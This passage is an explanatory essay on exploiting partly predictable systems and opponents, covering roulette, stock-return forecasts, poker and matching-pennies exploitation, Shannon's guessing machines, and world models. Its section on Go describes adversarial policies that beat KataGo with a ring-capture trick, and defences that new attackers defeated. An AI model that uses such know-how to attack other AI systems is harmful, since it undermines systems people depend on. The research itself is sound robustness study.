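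A tilted wheel is much easier to predict, because the ball tends to leave the rim on the same side. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who worked on roulette with Shannon, wrote in 1969 that about a third of the wheels he had studied in Las Vegas were tilted enough to exploit. He claimed an expected return of 15% on these wheels, or 44% with a pocket-sized computer. In 2004, London police arrested three gamblers who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz casino, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones. The gamblers had broken no law and kept the money.

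Small and Tse conclude that such predictions are probably possible in a real casino but that the margin is "quite slim". A casino could remove it with small changes to the wheel or to how the croupier launches the ball.

### Why a tiny R² can matter to an investor

Investors' forecasts of next month's stock market return usually have an R² below 1%. If returns and forecasts followed bell curves centred on zero, an R² of 0.43% would mean predicting the direction correctly about 52% of the time.

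Campbell and Thompson (2008) worked out what such a forecast is worth in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*. They write the return on stocks above the riskless interest rate as μ + x + ε, where μ is the long-run average, x is the part the investor can forecast, and ε is noise. Both x and ε average zero. The total variance σ² is the variance of x plus the variance of ε, and R² is the share of σ² that comes from x.

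The investor wants a high expected return but dislikes variance, to a degree given by her risk aversion γ. Her best plan is to invest a share of her wealth in stocks equal to their expected excess return divided by γ times the variance she faces. Without the forecast, this share is μ/(γσ²), and her portfolio earns an average excess return of

μ²/(γσ²) = S²/γ.

Here S = μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk. (With γ = 1, this investor stakes much as Kelly's gambler does. A 51% bet has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of almost one, so she stakes 2%.)

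With the forecast, she invests more when x is high and less when it is low. The variation in x is no longer a risk to her, so the variance she faces is only σ²(1 − R²). Her average excess return becomes

(S² + R²)/(γ(1 − R²)).

The proportional increase over investing without the forecast is

R²/(1 − R²) × (1 + S²)/S².

This is close to R²/S² when R² and S² are both small. The investor should therefore compare R² with the squared Sharpe ratio, which is also small for monthly returns because stocks rise slowly compared with how much they fluctuate.

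In US data from 1871 to 2005, the stock market's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, or 1.2% when squared. One of the better predictors of returns was the market's average earnings over the past ten years divided by its current price. Its monthly R² was 0.43%, about 36% of the squared Sharpe ratio, so an investor who used it could have raised her average excess return by about 36%, or 1.7 percentage points a year if her risk aversion was three. For annual forecasts, the R² was 7.9% and the squared Sharpe ratio was 11.8%, so her return could have risen by 67%.

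Part of the extra return compensates the investor for taking more risk. Campbell and Thompson allowed for this by calculating what an investor would pay each year for the forecasts if she could not bet against stocks or borrow more than half her wealth to buy them. Many of the forecasts were worth half a percentage point a year or more, before the costs of extra trading. Campbell and Thompson add that investors should be suspicious of a regression with a large R², because it would be "too profitable to believe".

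The R² figures come from forecasts made only with data available at the time, which is a difficult test. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch had found that standard predictors almost always did worse on it than a forecast equal to the past average return. Campbell and Thompson got better results by applying economic common sense. They ignored a predictor whenever its estimated effect had the wrong sign, and they replaced any forecast that stocks would do worse than the riskless rate with a forecast that stocks would match it.

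Even a real edge of this size is hard to confirm. With an R² of 0.43%, the estimated correlation would need about 930 months of data, or nearly 78 years, to be two standard errors above zero. *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of Campbell and Thompson's paper, showed that a variable with real and stable predictive power is still quite likely to predict poorly for long periods.

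### Can forecasts that fit badly make money?

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, went further and argued that a forecast can be profitable even when its R² is negative, which means that it has larger squared errors than a simple benchmark. (The first of them is the economist Bryan Kelly, not the inventor of the betting formula.)

This is correct as a general point. Suppose a return averages zero and forecasts of it have an R² of 0.43%. Multiplying every forecast by ten makes them far too large and lowers the R² to −34%, but they are right about the direction exactly as often as before. An investor who divides all her positions by ten gets the original results. Even if she doesn't, her Sharpe ratio stays the same, because her average gain and her risk have grown in the same proportion. But if she takes the inflated forecasts literally when deciding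 how much to stake, she will bet too much, like the gambler who believed in 55%.

The dispute is over whether Kelly and colleagues' own strategy found anything real. They turned 15 standard predictors into as many as 12,000 by taking sines and cosines of random combinations, then fitted models to as few as 12 months of data at a time. The models fit the past months perfectly, and classical statistical theory implies that such models should forecast new months poorly. Most had a clearly negative R², but a strategy that moved money in and out of the US stock market based on their forecasts had an annual Sharpe ratio up to about 0.47 higher than holding the market. The improvement was about three standard errors from zero, and the strategy cut its holdings ahead of 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period.

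Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the models learned almost nothing. When a model has far more predictors than months of data, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in those months, with the most weight on months when the predictors were closest to their current values. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so these are nearly always the most recent months. The strategy therefore follows momentum, buying after the market has risen, and takes smaller positions when the predictors have been volatile. This happened to be profitable in the twentieth century.

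To test this explanation, Nagel altered the historical returns so that falls tended to follow rises. A method that learned from its data should have bet on reversals, or at least stopped betting on momentum. The strategy kept betting on momentum and earned less than its market risk alone would have earned. Nagel also scrambled the 15 predictors to remove most of their information about returns, while keeping their slow movements and changes in volatility. The strategy did almost as well as it had with the original predictors.

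Other critics raise different objections. According to Nagel, Daniel Buncic (2025) found that the benefit of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. Hasan Fallahgoul (2025) derived limits on what anyone can learn from samples this short and concluded that the samples are too small to reveal complex relationships. Álvaro Cartea and colleagues (2025) showed that errors in measuring the predictors can limit the gains.

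Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish the number of predictors in a model from its effective complexity, which can be much lower, and discuss how complex models learn from small samples.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, trace the profits to an even simpler rule than Nagel's momentum strategy, which is to forecast the average return of the past 12 months. They measured the predictors as deviations from their averages and added a constant term to the model, neither of which the original study did. With 12,000 predictors and the original study's preferred setting, the strategy's profits then had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the 12-month average. From 1931 to 2020 the strategy had a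 Sharpe ratio of 0.45, against 0.51 for holding the market, and after 1975 it earned no significant return beyond what its market risk would explain.

In their results for 1931 to 1974, the version with no penalty on large coefficients had an R² of −2% but a Sharpe ratio of 0.56, compared with 0.46 for the market. A poor fit therefore accompanied better performance, but most of the profit came from the past year's average return, which can be calculated without a complex model.

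Nagel's altered returns are the most persuasive evidence in this dispute, since a method that makes the same bet whether or not a pattern exists can't have learned it from the data. They don't show that complex models are useless with longer samples or better settings. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) compares models of this kind with a forecast of zero and finds that whether they do better depends on shrinkage, a penalty that pulls a model's estimates towards zero. With too little shrinkage, the model does worse than the zero forecast however strong the signal is. The weaker the signal, the more shrinkage the model needs. The signal must also be stronger if the relationship between predictors and returns changes over time. In a test on US stocks, Laguerre used these results to set a minimum amount of shrinkage, and the resulting portfolios did substantially better than a strategy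 that bets on recent price moves reversing.

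## How can a player exploit an opponent it can only partly predict?

Exploiting a pattern in an opponent's play can be risky even when the pattern is real, because the opponent may notice that he is losing and change his play. A roulette wheel, by contrast, behaves the same way whether or not anyone has learned to predict it.

The simplest example is matching pennies. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Alice wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. If Alice shows heads with probability x and Bob with probability y, she expects to win (2x − 1)(2y − 1) dollars a round. Her equilibrium strategy is to show heads at random half the time, which earns her zero on average whatever Bob does. Her advantage is the amount she expects to win above that.

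Suppose Bob shows heads 60% of the time. If Alice always shows heads, she wins 60% of rounds and gains an average of 0.2 dollars a round, while equilibrium play would gain her nothing on average. But if Bob notices and switches to tails, she loses a dollar every round until she stops. Each of those losses cancels the expected gain from five rounds in which Bob keeps to his old habit, so always showing heads is profitable only if he keeps to it in more than five sixths of the rounds.

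Alice also has to discover the habit. It takes about 100 rounds for a frequency of 60% to be two standard errors above 50%. She can play at random while she watches, which loses her nothing on average. But Bob can mislead her without losing anything on average either, because every pattern gives him the same average payoff while she plays at random. He can favour heads for 100 rounds, wait for her to start exploiting the pattern, and then show tails.

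### How much should Alice trust her forecast?

Alice could compromise by following her forecast in a randomly chosen fraction λ of rounds and playing the equilibrium strategy in the rest. If Bob keeps showing heads 60% of the time, she gains an average of 0.2λ a round. If he switches to always showing tails, she loses an average of λ a round, so choosing a smaller λ reduces her possible loss and her gain in the same proportion.

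Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* that no strategy improves on this compromise in matching pennies. (A type here is one of the ways an opponent might behave.) They measure how far Alice's payoff falls short of what she could earn if she knew Bob's true probabilities. Her missed opportunity is the largest shortfall when her belief about Bob is correct, and her risk is the largest shortfall when it may be wrong. The compromise has a missed opportunity of 1 − λ and a risk of 1 + λ, so the two always add up to 2.

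The proof needs only two extreme cases. Suppose Alice believes that Bob always shows tails. If she is right, perfect play would earn her 1, so to fall short of that by at most 1 − λ, she must show heads with probability at most (1 − λ)/2. If she is wrong and Bob always shows heads, she earns at most −λ when she could have earned 1, a shortfall of at least 1 + λ.

Equilibrium play has a risk of 1 by this measure, because it would also make no profit against a Bob who always showed heads. Trusting the forecast completely has a risk of 2. Li and colleagues show that the same kind of compromise works in any fair game, with both quantities multiplied by the largest possible payoff. Their proof that nobody can do better applies to worst-case games, such as matching pennies. Other games may allow more gain for the same exposure.

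### Restricted responses in poker

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) studied two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They had several poker programs play a simple opponent that called and raised at random, usually for five million hands, and counted what each program did in each kind of situation. From these counts they computed a best response, the strategy that wins the most against an opponent that plays exactly as modelled.

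The best responses did well against the programs they were designed for and badly against almost everything else. One highly exploitable program, A60, lost 2.17 small bets per hand to the best response built for it, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. But A60 beat every best response that Johanson and colleagues had built for another program. The best response built for the program S1399 won 30% less against S1239 than the one built for S1239 did, even though the two programs differed only in how long their designers had let them compute.

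Johanson and colleagues therefore solved a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however he likes. The exploiter's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. For values in between, the exploiter prepares for an opponent who probably has the suspected weakness but might play to punish her for trying to exploit it. A strategy's exploitability is the most it can lose relative to the value of the game. They prove that no strategy with the same exploitability as a restricted Nash response wins more against the model.

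In matching pennies, the method exploits Bob either fully or not at all. Suppose he must follow his 60% habit with probability p. As long as p is below 5/6, he can use his free rounds to bring his overall frequency of heads back to 50%, and Alice's restricted response is to play at random. Above 5/6 he can't fully compensate, and she should always show heads. Poker involves many different decisions, and some of the opponent's mistakes are much safer to punish than others. Johanson and colleagues found that a player could remove most of the exposure by giving up a little of the winnings against the model.

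The table shows results, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, for strategies aimed at a program called PsOpti4. Johanson and colleagues chose p so that the restricted response could lose at most about 100.

| Strategy | Winnings against PsOpti4 | Average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 |
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 43 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 36 | 56 |

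The restricted response won more than twice as much from its target as equilibrium play did. Its average against the whole group was slightly lower, so a player who had no idea which program she was facing would have done better with the equilibrium strategy. The restricted response designed for A60, a very weak opponent, won 582 from it, compared with 2,170 for the best response, which had no limit on exposure, and 93 for equilibrium play.

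In another test, a program chose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands, favouring those that had been winning. When the four were restricted responses, the program beat two competition programs it had no model of, and by a larger margin than equilibrium play did. It did poorly against them when the four were best responses.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

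A restricted response still accepts some expected loss if the opponent is strong. In 2015, the computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without accepting any such loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that they had earlier conjectured this was impossible.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes a method that depends on "gifts" from the opponent. An opponent makes a gift when he plays a strategy that does worse against one of the exploiter's equilibrium strategies than another strategy would have. The exploiter then earns more than the value of the game without taking any risk, and she can risk the surplus later.

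Matching pennies has no gifts, because all of Bob's choices do equally well against random play. Suppose the rules also let Bob leave his coin in his pocket, which costs him a dollar whatever Alice shows. If he does this once while she is playing her equilibrium strategy, she is a dollar ahead. Showing heads with certainty can lose her at most a dollar a round, so she can now do it for one round and still be sure of at least breaking even on average.

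In one version of the method, the exploiter keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each round she adds what her strategy earns on average against the opponent's actual move, minus the value of the game. She plays her best response when the total is at least as large as that response's exploitability, and an equilibrium strategy otherwise. In poker, where she may not know everything the opponent would have done, she assumes the worst case for herself about whatever she doesn't know.

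If Bob pockets his coin once and then shows heads 60% of the time, Alice has a two-thirds chance of eventually losing her dollar and returning to random play. Otherwise, she keeps gaining an average of 0.2 dollars a round. If she starts with five dollars of gifts, the chance of losing them all falls to 13%. The gifts serve as a bankroll, and as with Kelly's gambler, a small edge is more likely to survive bad luck when each bet is small relative to the bankroll.

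The method requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game. Jeary and Turrini adapted the method by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of a fixed strategy the player already has. The guarantee is weaker, since that worst case may be a loss, but a player with an imperfect strategy can use the adapted method.

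### Checking the strategy instead of the model

These methods don't specify how much evidence a player needs before acting on a pattern. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, study this question in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game that researchers use for testing. Their agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in twelve broad kinds of situation. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole range of plausible values lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The statistical test accounts for repeated checking during a match and limits the chance of ever flagging a false weakness to at most 5%. The agent then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence.

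The agent uses this cautious model to compute restricted responses. Before playing one, it calculates the most any opponent could win against that response and rejects it if the amount exceeds a preset limit. A wrong model can therefore make the agent miss a gain, but it can't push the expected loss above the limit. In one of Li and Huang's examples, a response with p = 0.5 achieved 46% of a best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

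Li and Huang found that, against 24 programmed opponents, this agent gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for strong proof before exploiting anything. Twelve of the opponents had small weaknesses spread over many decisions, and the agent that waited never acted against any of them in the main experiment. A third agent, which used the same model but randomly mixed the best response with equilibrium play, exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. This mixing is optimal in matching pennies, but in poker it is much worse than a restricted response.

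The calculation requires a game small enough for a computer to search in full. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, the agent often had not confirmed any weakness by the end of a short match, although it confirmed more weaknesses in longer matches.

### The Bell Labs guessing machines

A much less detailed model of an opponent than these can still be useful. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies against people. His colleague Claude Shannon then built a simpler one, which he described in a 1953 memorandum, *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine*.

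Shannon's machine classified the player's situation using only the last two rounds: whether he won or lost the first, whether he then kept or changed his choice, and whether he won or lost the second. This gives eight possible situations. For each one, the machine stored whether the player had kept or changed his choice each of the last two times he was in it.

Suppose the player had just lost, changed his choice and lost again. If he had changed his choice the last two times he was in this situation, the machine predicted that he would change it again and played accordingly. If he had changed it once and repeated it once, the machine chose at random, so it usually took no risk when it had found no pattern. Its entire model of the player was sixteen yes-or-no facts.

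In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), Hagelbarger reported that his machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%. That is an average gain of about 0.065 per round at stakes of one. A machine playing at random would have less than one chance in ten billion of doing as well. When Hagelbarger and Shannon connected their machines to play each other, Shannon's simpler machine won by about 55 to 45.

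In theory, a player who knew how Shannon's machine worked could win 75% of rounds against it. Whenever the machine was about to follow a pattern, the player could break the pattern and be certain to win. The machine would then play at random the next time that situation came up, and the player could use that round to start a new pattern. The player would win all of the rounds in which the machine followed a pattern and half of those in which it played at random, but would have to keep track of all eight situations mentally.

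### Rock, paper, scissors

People also follow patterns when they play rock, paper, scissors. In a 2014 experiment, Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six. Players tended to repeat a move that had just won. After a loss, they tended to shift to the next move in the sequence rock, paper, scissors. Psychologists and game theorists call this pattern win-stay, lose-shift.

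A weak tendency in an opponent's play is enough for an advantage. Suppose a player who has just won with rock plays rock again 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who answers with paper wins 40% of those rounds, loses 30% and draws the rest. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, she gains an average of 0.1 per round. She comes out ahead because he plays rock more often than scissors, even though he plays something other than rock 60% of the time.

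Borghetti (2008), in *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments*, points out that if everyone in a ranked rock, paper, scissors tournament plays the equilibrium strategy, they all score about zero and luck decides the ranking. A player who wants to stand out has to predict someone. If all her opponents are playing at random, departing from equilibrium doesn't lower her average score, so she can be exploited only if another player is making predictions too.

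### Winning without knowing the score

A player can exploit an opponent's perfectly regular habit with very little information. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, consider a player who sees only her opponent's moves. She doesn't know which moves beat which and never learns who won a round. The rules are the same for both players, each round ends in a win, loss or draw, and every move beats at least one move and loses to at least one. The opponent knows the rules but chooses his moves by a fixed, biased method.

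The simplest such opponent always plays a move that would have beaten the player's last one. Suppose the game is rock, paper, scissors, but she doesn't know the rules. She plays rock, paper, scissors and then rock again. In the second, third and fourth rounds he plays paper, scissors and rock, which shows her what beats each move. She also knows that he will answer her last rock with paper, so she plays scissors in the fifth round and wins. She can win every later round the same way.

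Blum and Dutz model five biases, with some variants, and for each give a method that wins nearly every round. The table gives their bounds for four of these biases in a game with three moves.

| Opponent's bias | What he does | Rounds she may fail to win |
|---|---|---|
| Short memory | Plays a move that beats her last one | 4 |
| Gambler's fallacy | Plays a move that beats the one she has used least, as if it were "due" | 8 |
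| Win-stay, lose-shift (counting a draw as a loss) | Repeats a winning move and otherwise takes the next one in a fixed order | 13 |
| Follow the leader | Plays the move that would have scored best against all her past moves | 14, plus prediction errors that become rarer as the match goes on |

The fifth opponent plays whichever move has had the highest average payoff when he used it.

Against an opponent who commits the gambler's fallacy, a player can keep playing a single move. If she avoids rock, he keeps expecting it and playing paper, so she beats him with scissors every time. Against an opponent who uses win-stay, lose-shift, each of her wins makes him change to a move she already expects.

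Predicting the opponent's next move is the easier part of the problem. The player can list every combination of rules and habits that the opponent might have, predict whatever the majority of them imply, and discard the ones that prove wrong, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining list. But Blum and Dutz construct a six-move game in which she predicts the opponent perfectly and believes that she is winning every round, but loses two rounds out of three and draws the third. She has settled on a set of rules that fits everything he has done but is wrong about which moves beat his. To avoid this, Blum and Dutz's methods force the opponent to reveal a winning answer to each move he might make.

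The results apply only to opponents who never act at random, and the player must know which bias the opponent has, or at least have a list of candidates. Even then, she may not learn how to win. An opponent who always plays the same move is easy to predict but teaches her nothing about which move beats it. She also can't distinguish an opponent who tries to beat her last move from one who tries to lose to it under reversed rules, because the two behave identically. The students in the rock, paper, scissors experiment only tended to follow win-stay, lose-shift, so nobody could have expected to beat them nearly every round.

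### Exploiting an opponent who learns

Even if Bob learns from experience, Alice can exploit him if she knows his learning rule, because the rule is also a pattern. Blum and Dutz's follow-the-leader opponent uses a standard learning method that is sensible against someone whose moves come from fixed probabilities.

Suppose Bob uses this learning rule in matching pennies. He counts how often Alice has shown each side and shows the opposite of the more common one, or heads when the counts are equal. Alice begins with heads and wins. She has now shown heads more often, so she knows Bob will show tails, and she wins by showing tails too. The counts are equal again, and she goes back to heads. She wins every round, even though his counts of heads and tails never differ by more than one. The rule fails because Bob is assuming that Alice shows each side with a fixed frequency, when she is choosing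 her moves according to what the rule will make him do.

Some learning methods randomise to avoid being exploited. Blum and Dutz note that if the opponent's method keeps his long-run results close to those of the best single move in hindsight, a player can hope for no more than the value of the game against him.

An agent can also discover how to exploit a learner without knowing its rule in advance. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other player does, each does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Unlike in matching pennies, one player's gain isn't always the other's loss.

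Weis and colleagues first trained a neural network against many different simple opponents whose choices depended only on the previous round. The network learned to identify the kind of opponent it faced and adapt its play within a 100-round match. They then stopped training this network and trained a second one against it. The first network could still adapt during a match, but its general approach no longer changed.

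The second network learned to extort the first. It acted so that the first network's best reply was to cooperate more, and then took a larger share of the rewards. The first network had learned to find the best reply to an apparently fixed opponent, and it did so here. When two networks that had both learned extortion trained against each other, their attempts to influence one another led them towards cooperation.

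### Knowing rivals' strategies in a market

A trader usually has many rivals, and her own presence changes the market she is trying to predict. In *Imperfect Oracles*, Borsi (2021) used a simulated stock market to study how much a trader would gain from knowing which strategies the others were using. Borsi measured this advantage as the trader's profit compared with the market average.

The simulation contained several well-known trading algorithms in varying proportions. An "oracle" ran the market once with a given mix of traders to find which algorithm made the most money per trader. Borsi then added one buyer and one seller that used this algorithm and ran the market again. The algorithm usually earned more than the average, but sometimes it earned less.

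To test how much accuracy mattered, Borsi misidentified each trader's algorithm to the oracle with some probability. In the first trial, Borsi found no clear effect on profits. More than half of the oracle's recommendations were wrong even when it knew every trader's algorithm, because the result of a single market run depended mostly on luck. Complete noise added only 7.5 wrong recommendations out of 455.

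Borsi then removed the weakest algorithm and averaged 50 runs for each recommendation and 50 for each result. This time, in six of the nine supply and demand patterns that produced usable data, profits fell as the noise increased, but they rose in the other three. Borsi suggests that in those three cases the two extra traders may have changed the market enough that the recommended algorithm was no longer the best.

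He estimates that perfect information raised profit by about 10% over no information in most cases. This figure is rough because it comes from one simulation with only nine market patterns, a third of which showed the opposite effect, and it is little guide to real markets. The failed first trial may be more informative. The oracle had exact information about the traders' strategies, but this was of little use until it could also reliably work out the best strategy against them.

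### Beating superhuman Go programs

An exploiter can even beat an opponent who is far better at the game. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022. They trained a program purely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go much better than any human.

During training, the attacking program could use KataGo's neural network to estimate how KataGo would reply to a move. These estimates were only partial predictions because they left out most of the search through possible continuations that KataGo does before it moves. The attacker still won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough for superhuman play.

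The attacker's most effective method was to lead KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo seemed to evaluate the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and it lost the game because it lost so many stones at once.

The attacker was bad at ordinary Go, and human amateurs could beat it easily. Like the best responses in the poker experiments, it had specialised in one opponent's mistakes. KataGo also couldn't learn from its defeats during a match and reverse its play, as Bob might in matching pennies. The same attack beat other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, though less often. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

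KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions that contained such rings. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training the Go program against them, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples without correcting the underlying mistake.

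## How much of the world must an agent model to act well?

The program that beat KataGo was bad at ordinary Go, but it could induce the one mistake it needed to win. Most agents have broader tasks, and researchers have long disagreed about how much these agents need to know. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Others think an agent needs a world model, an internal representation of how its actions change its surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for several things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

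Two groups of theorems seem to conflict. The first shows that an agent can plan perfectly with a model that is wrong about most of what it will observe, while the second shows that an agent able to meet a wide enough range of goals must have learned accurate probabilities for the results of its actions.

### Models that are right only about payoffs

In the fruit grower example, covering the trees costs 30 a night, and on one night in five a frost does 100 of damage to uncovered trees. Suppose the grower's model instead predicts a light frost every night that does 20 of damage. The model is wrong every night, because there is either no frost or a much worse one. But it gives the correct average damage, 20 a night. This is less than the cost of covering the trees, so she leaves them uncovered, as she would if she knew the true odds of frost.

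Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model of this kind value equivalent to the real environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and the value of a state is the total reward it can expect from there if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less. A planning agent can calculate values by starting with a guess v and repeatedly replacing it with

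E[r + γv(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below one. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this calculation gives the same result with the model as with the real environment, for every policy and function in the sets. The model may predict the wrong next state as long as the average of v comes out right.

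The equivalence can fail for a policy outside the set. Suppose the grower buys a heater that costs 5 a night and protects the trees from light frosts but not from severe ones. According to her model, heating costs 5 a night in total, so she heats every night. But she pays the 5 and still loses an average of 20 to severe frosts, which is worse than doing nothing.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Proper Value Equivalence* that if a model gives the correct value for every policy that never chooses at random, the best policy according to the model is also the best in the real environment. This guarantee can fail if the model is wrong about even one of these policies, because that one may be the only best policy. Many different models usually meet the condition, since a model can be completely wrong about any feature of the environment that never affects the value of any policy.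 Clouds drifting behind the action in a video game could be such a feature.

An agent with limited capacity benefits from ignoring details that don't matter to its task. In their 2020 experiments, Grimm and colleagues limited the complexity of the models an agent could learn for three simple tasks: finding its way through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained to get values (expected future rewards) right generally led to better decisions than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the limits were tight.

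The best-known program of this type is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and also learned to play Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the actual rules of each game to look ahead, but MuZero had to learn its own model. It converted the board or screen into a list of numbers and learned to calculate how each possible move would change them. From these numbers it predicted the reward, the value of the position and the most promising moves. Its training compared those predictions with what happened in play and with the results of its own searches, but never required the numbers to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen.

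Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero in this way also limits its errors in estimating the values of policies. They used this connection to modify MuZero and got a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

Sometimes an agent can do without correct values too. Suppose it has two buttons. The first leads to an environment so chaotic that nobody can predict it even one step ahead, while the second always gives the largest possible reward. The agent should always press the second button and has no reason to learn about the first environment. If the second button gave slightly less, the agent would need to know whether the first gave more on average, but it still wouldn't need to predict what happens there at each step. An unpredictable environment therefore doesn't necessarily limit an agent's performance, although real tasks may rarely offer a guaranteed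 maximum reward.

### What varied goals require

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent has to learn much more if it must be competent at enough different goals. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other.
- Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability.
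- A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
- The agent never acts at random, and for every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.5 may succeed only half as often as a perfect agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who knows what the agent would do for each goal can work out the probability P of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

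√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof turns each unknown probability into a choice between two bets. Imagine a robot and a door that opens on 20% of pushes. The robot's goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open on at most k of 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose which button to press first. A perfect robot presses blue if k is 19 or less and red if k is 20 or more, because the door is more likely than not to open at least 20 times, and also more likely than not to open at most 20 times. An observer who tries every k can see where the robot switches from blue to red and infer that the door opens on about 20% of pushes.

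A less competent robot can press the wrong button only when the two chances of success are fairly close. Even with δ = 0.5, it must press blue if k is 17 or less and red if k is 22 or more, so the observer can place the probability between 18% and 22%. The general formula guarantees only an error of less than 6 percentage points for these goals, which have a depth of 201. More pushes would give a more precise estimate.

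Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The observer still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

The result depends on the agent pursuing goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at reaching any desired state in a single step without its choices revealing anything about the size of the probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and it would choose the same action whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

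The observer recovers a set of one-step probabilities, which can be combined to simulate the environment over many steps. An agent can have an accurate model in this sense without being able to predict what will happen. For example, an agent that knows the exact odds at roulette still can't predict the next number.

The model may also omit rare events. At a depth of 201 with δ = 0.5, the bound allows an error of about 0.4 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 0.1%, so the agent could treat that transition as impossible. This gap might be serious if the rare event were a disaster, since the theorem measures performance only by whether the agent reaches its goal.

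Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model, which contradicts Brooks. Their theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information for an observer to reconstruct such a model. But they note that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that reacts as Brooks described could satisfy the theorem if its reactions were good enough for every goal.

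### Are the test goals too strange?

Getting a door to open at most 19 times in 100 pushes is a goal few people have, and it is very close to a direct question about the probability that the door opens. A robot could be good at ordinary errands but bad at goals like this, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small subset of the goals and that other subsets would probably work too.

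*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this reply more convincing by using simpler goals. Each goal lets the agent choose between only two sequences, such as the door opening on the next push or staying shut for the next eight. If the door opens 20% of the time, a perfect robot will choose the single opening over eight failures in a row, which have a 17% chance, but not over seven, which have a 21% chance. These two choices show that the probability is between about 19% and 20%. Cifuentes proves that with longer sequences the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound. The proof covers agents that succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent.

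The original theorem also excluded agents that act at random. Cifuentes proves that such an agent must still have learned the probabilities, again if δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, the agent could choose a button by tossing a coin every time, so we couldn't infer from its choices that it had learned the probabilities.

### Average performance and memory

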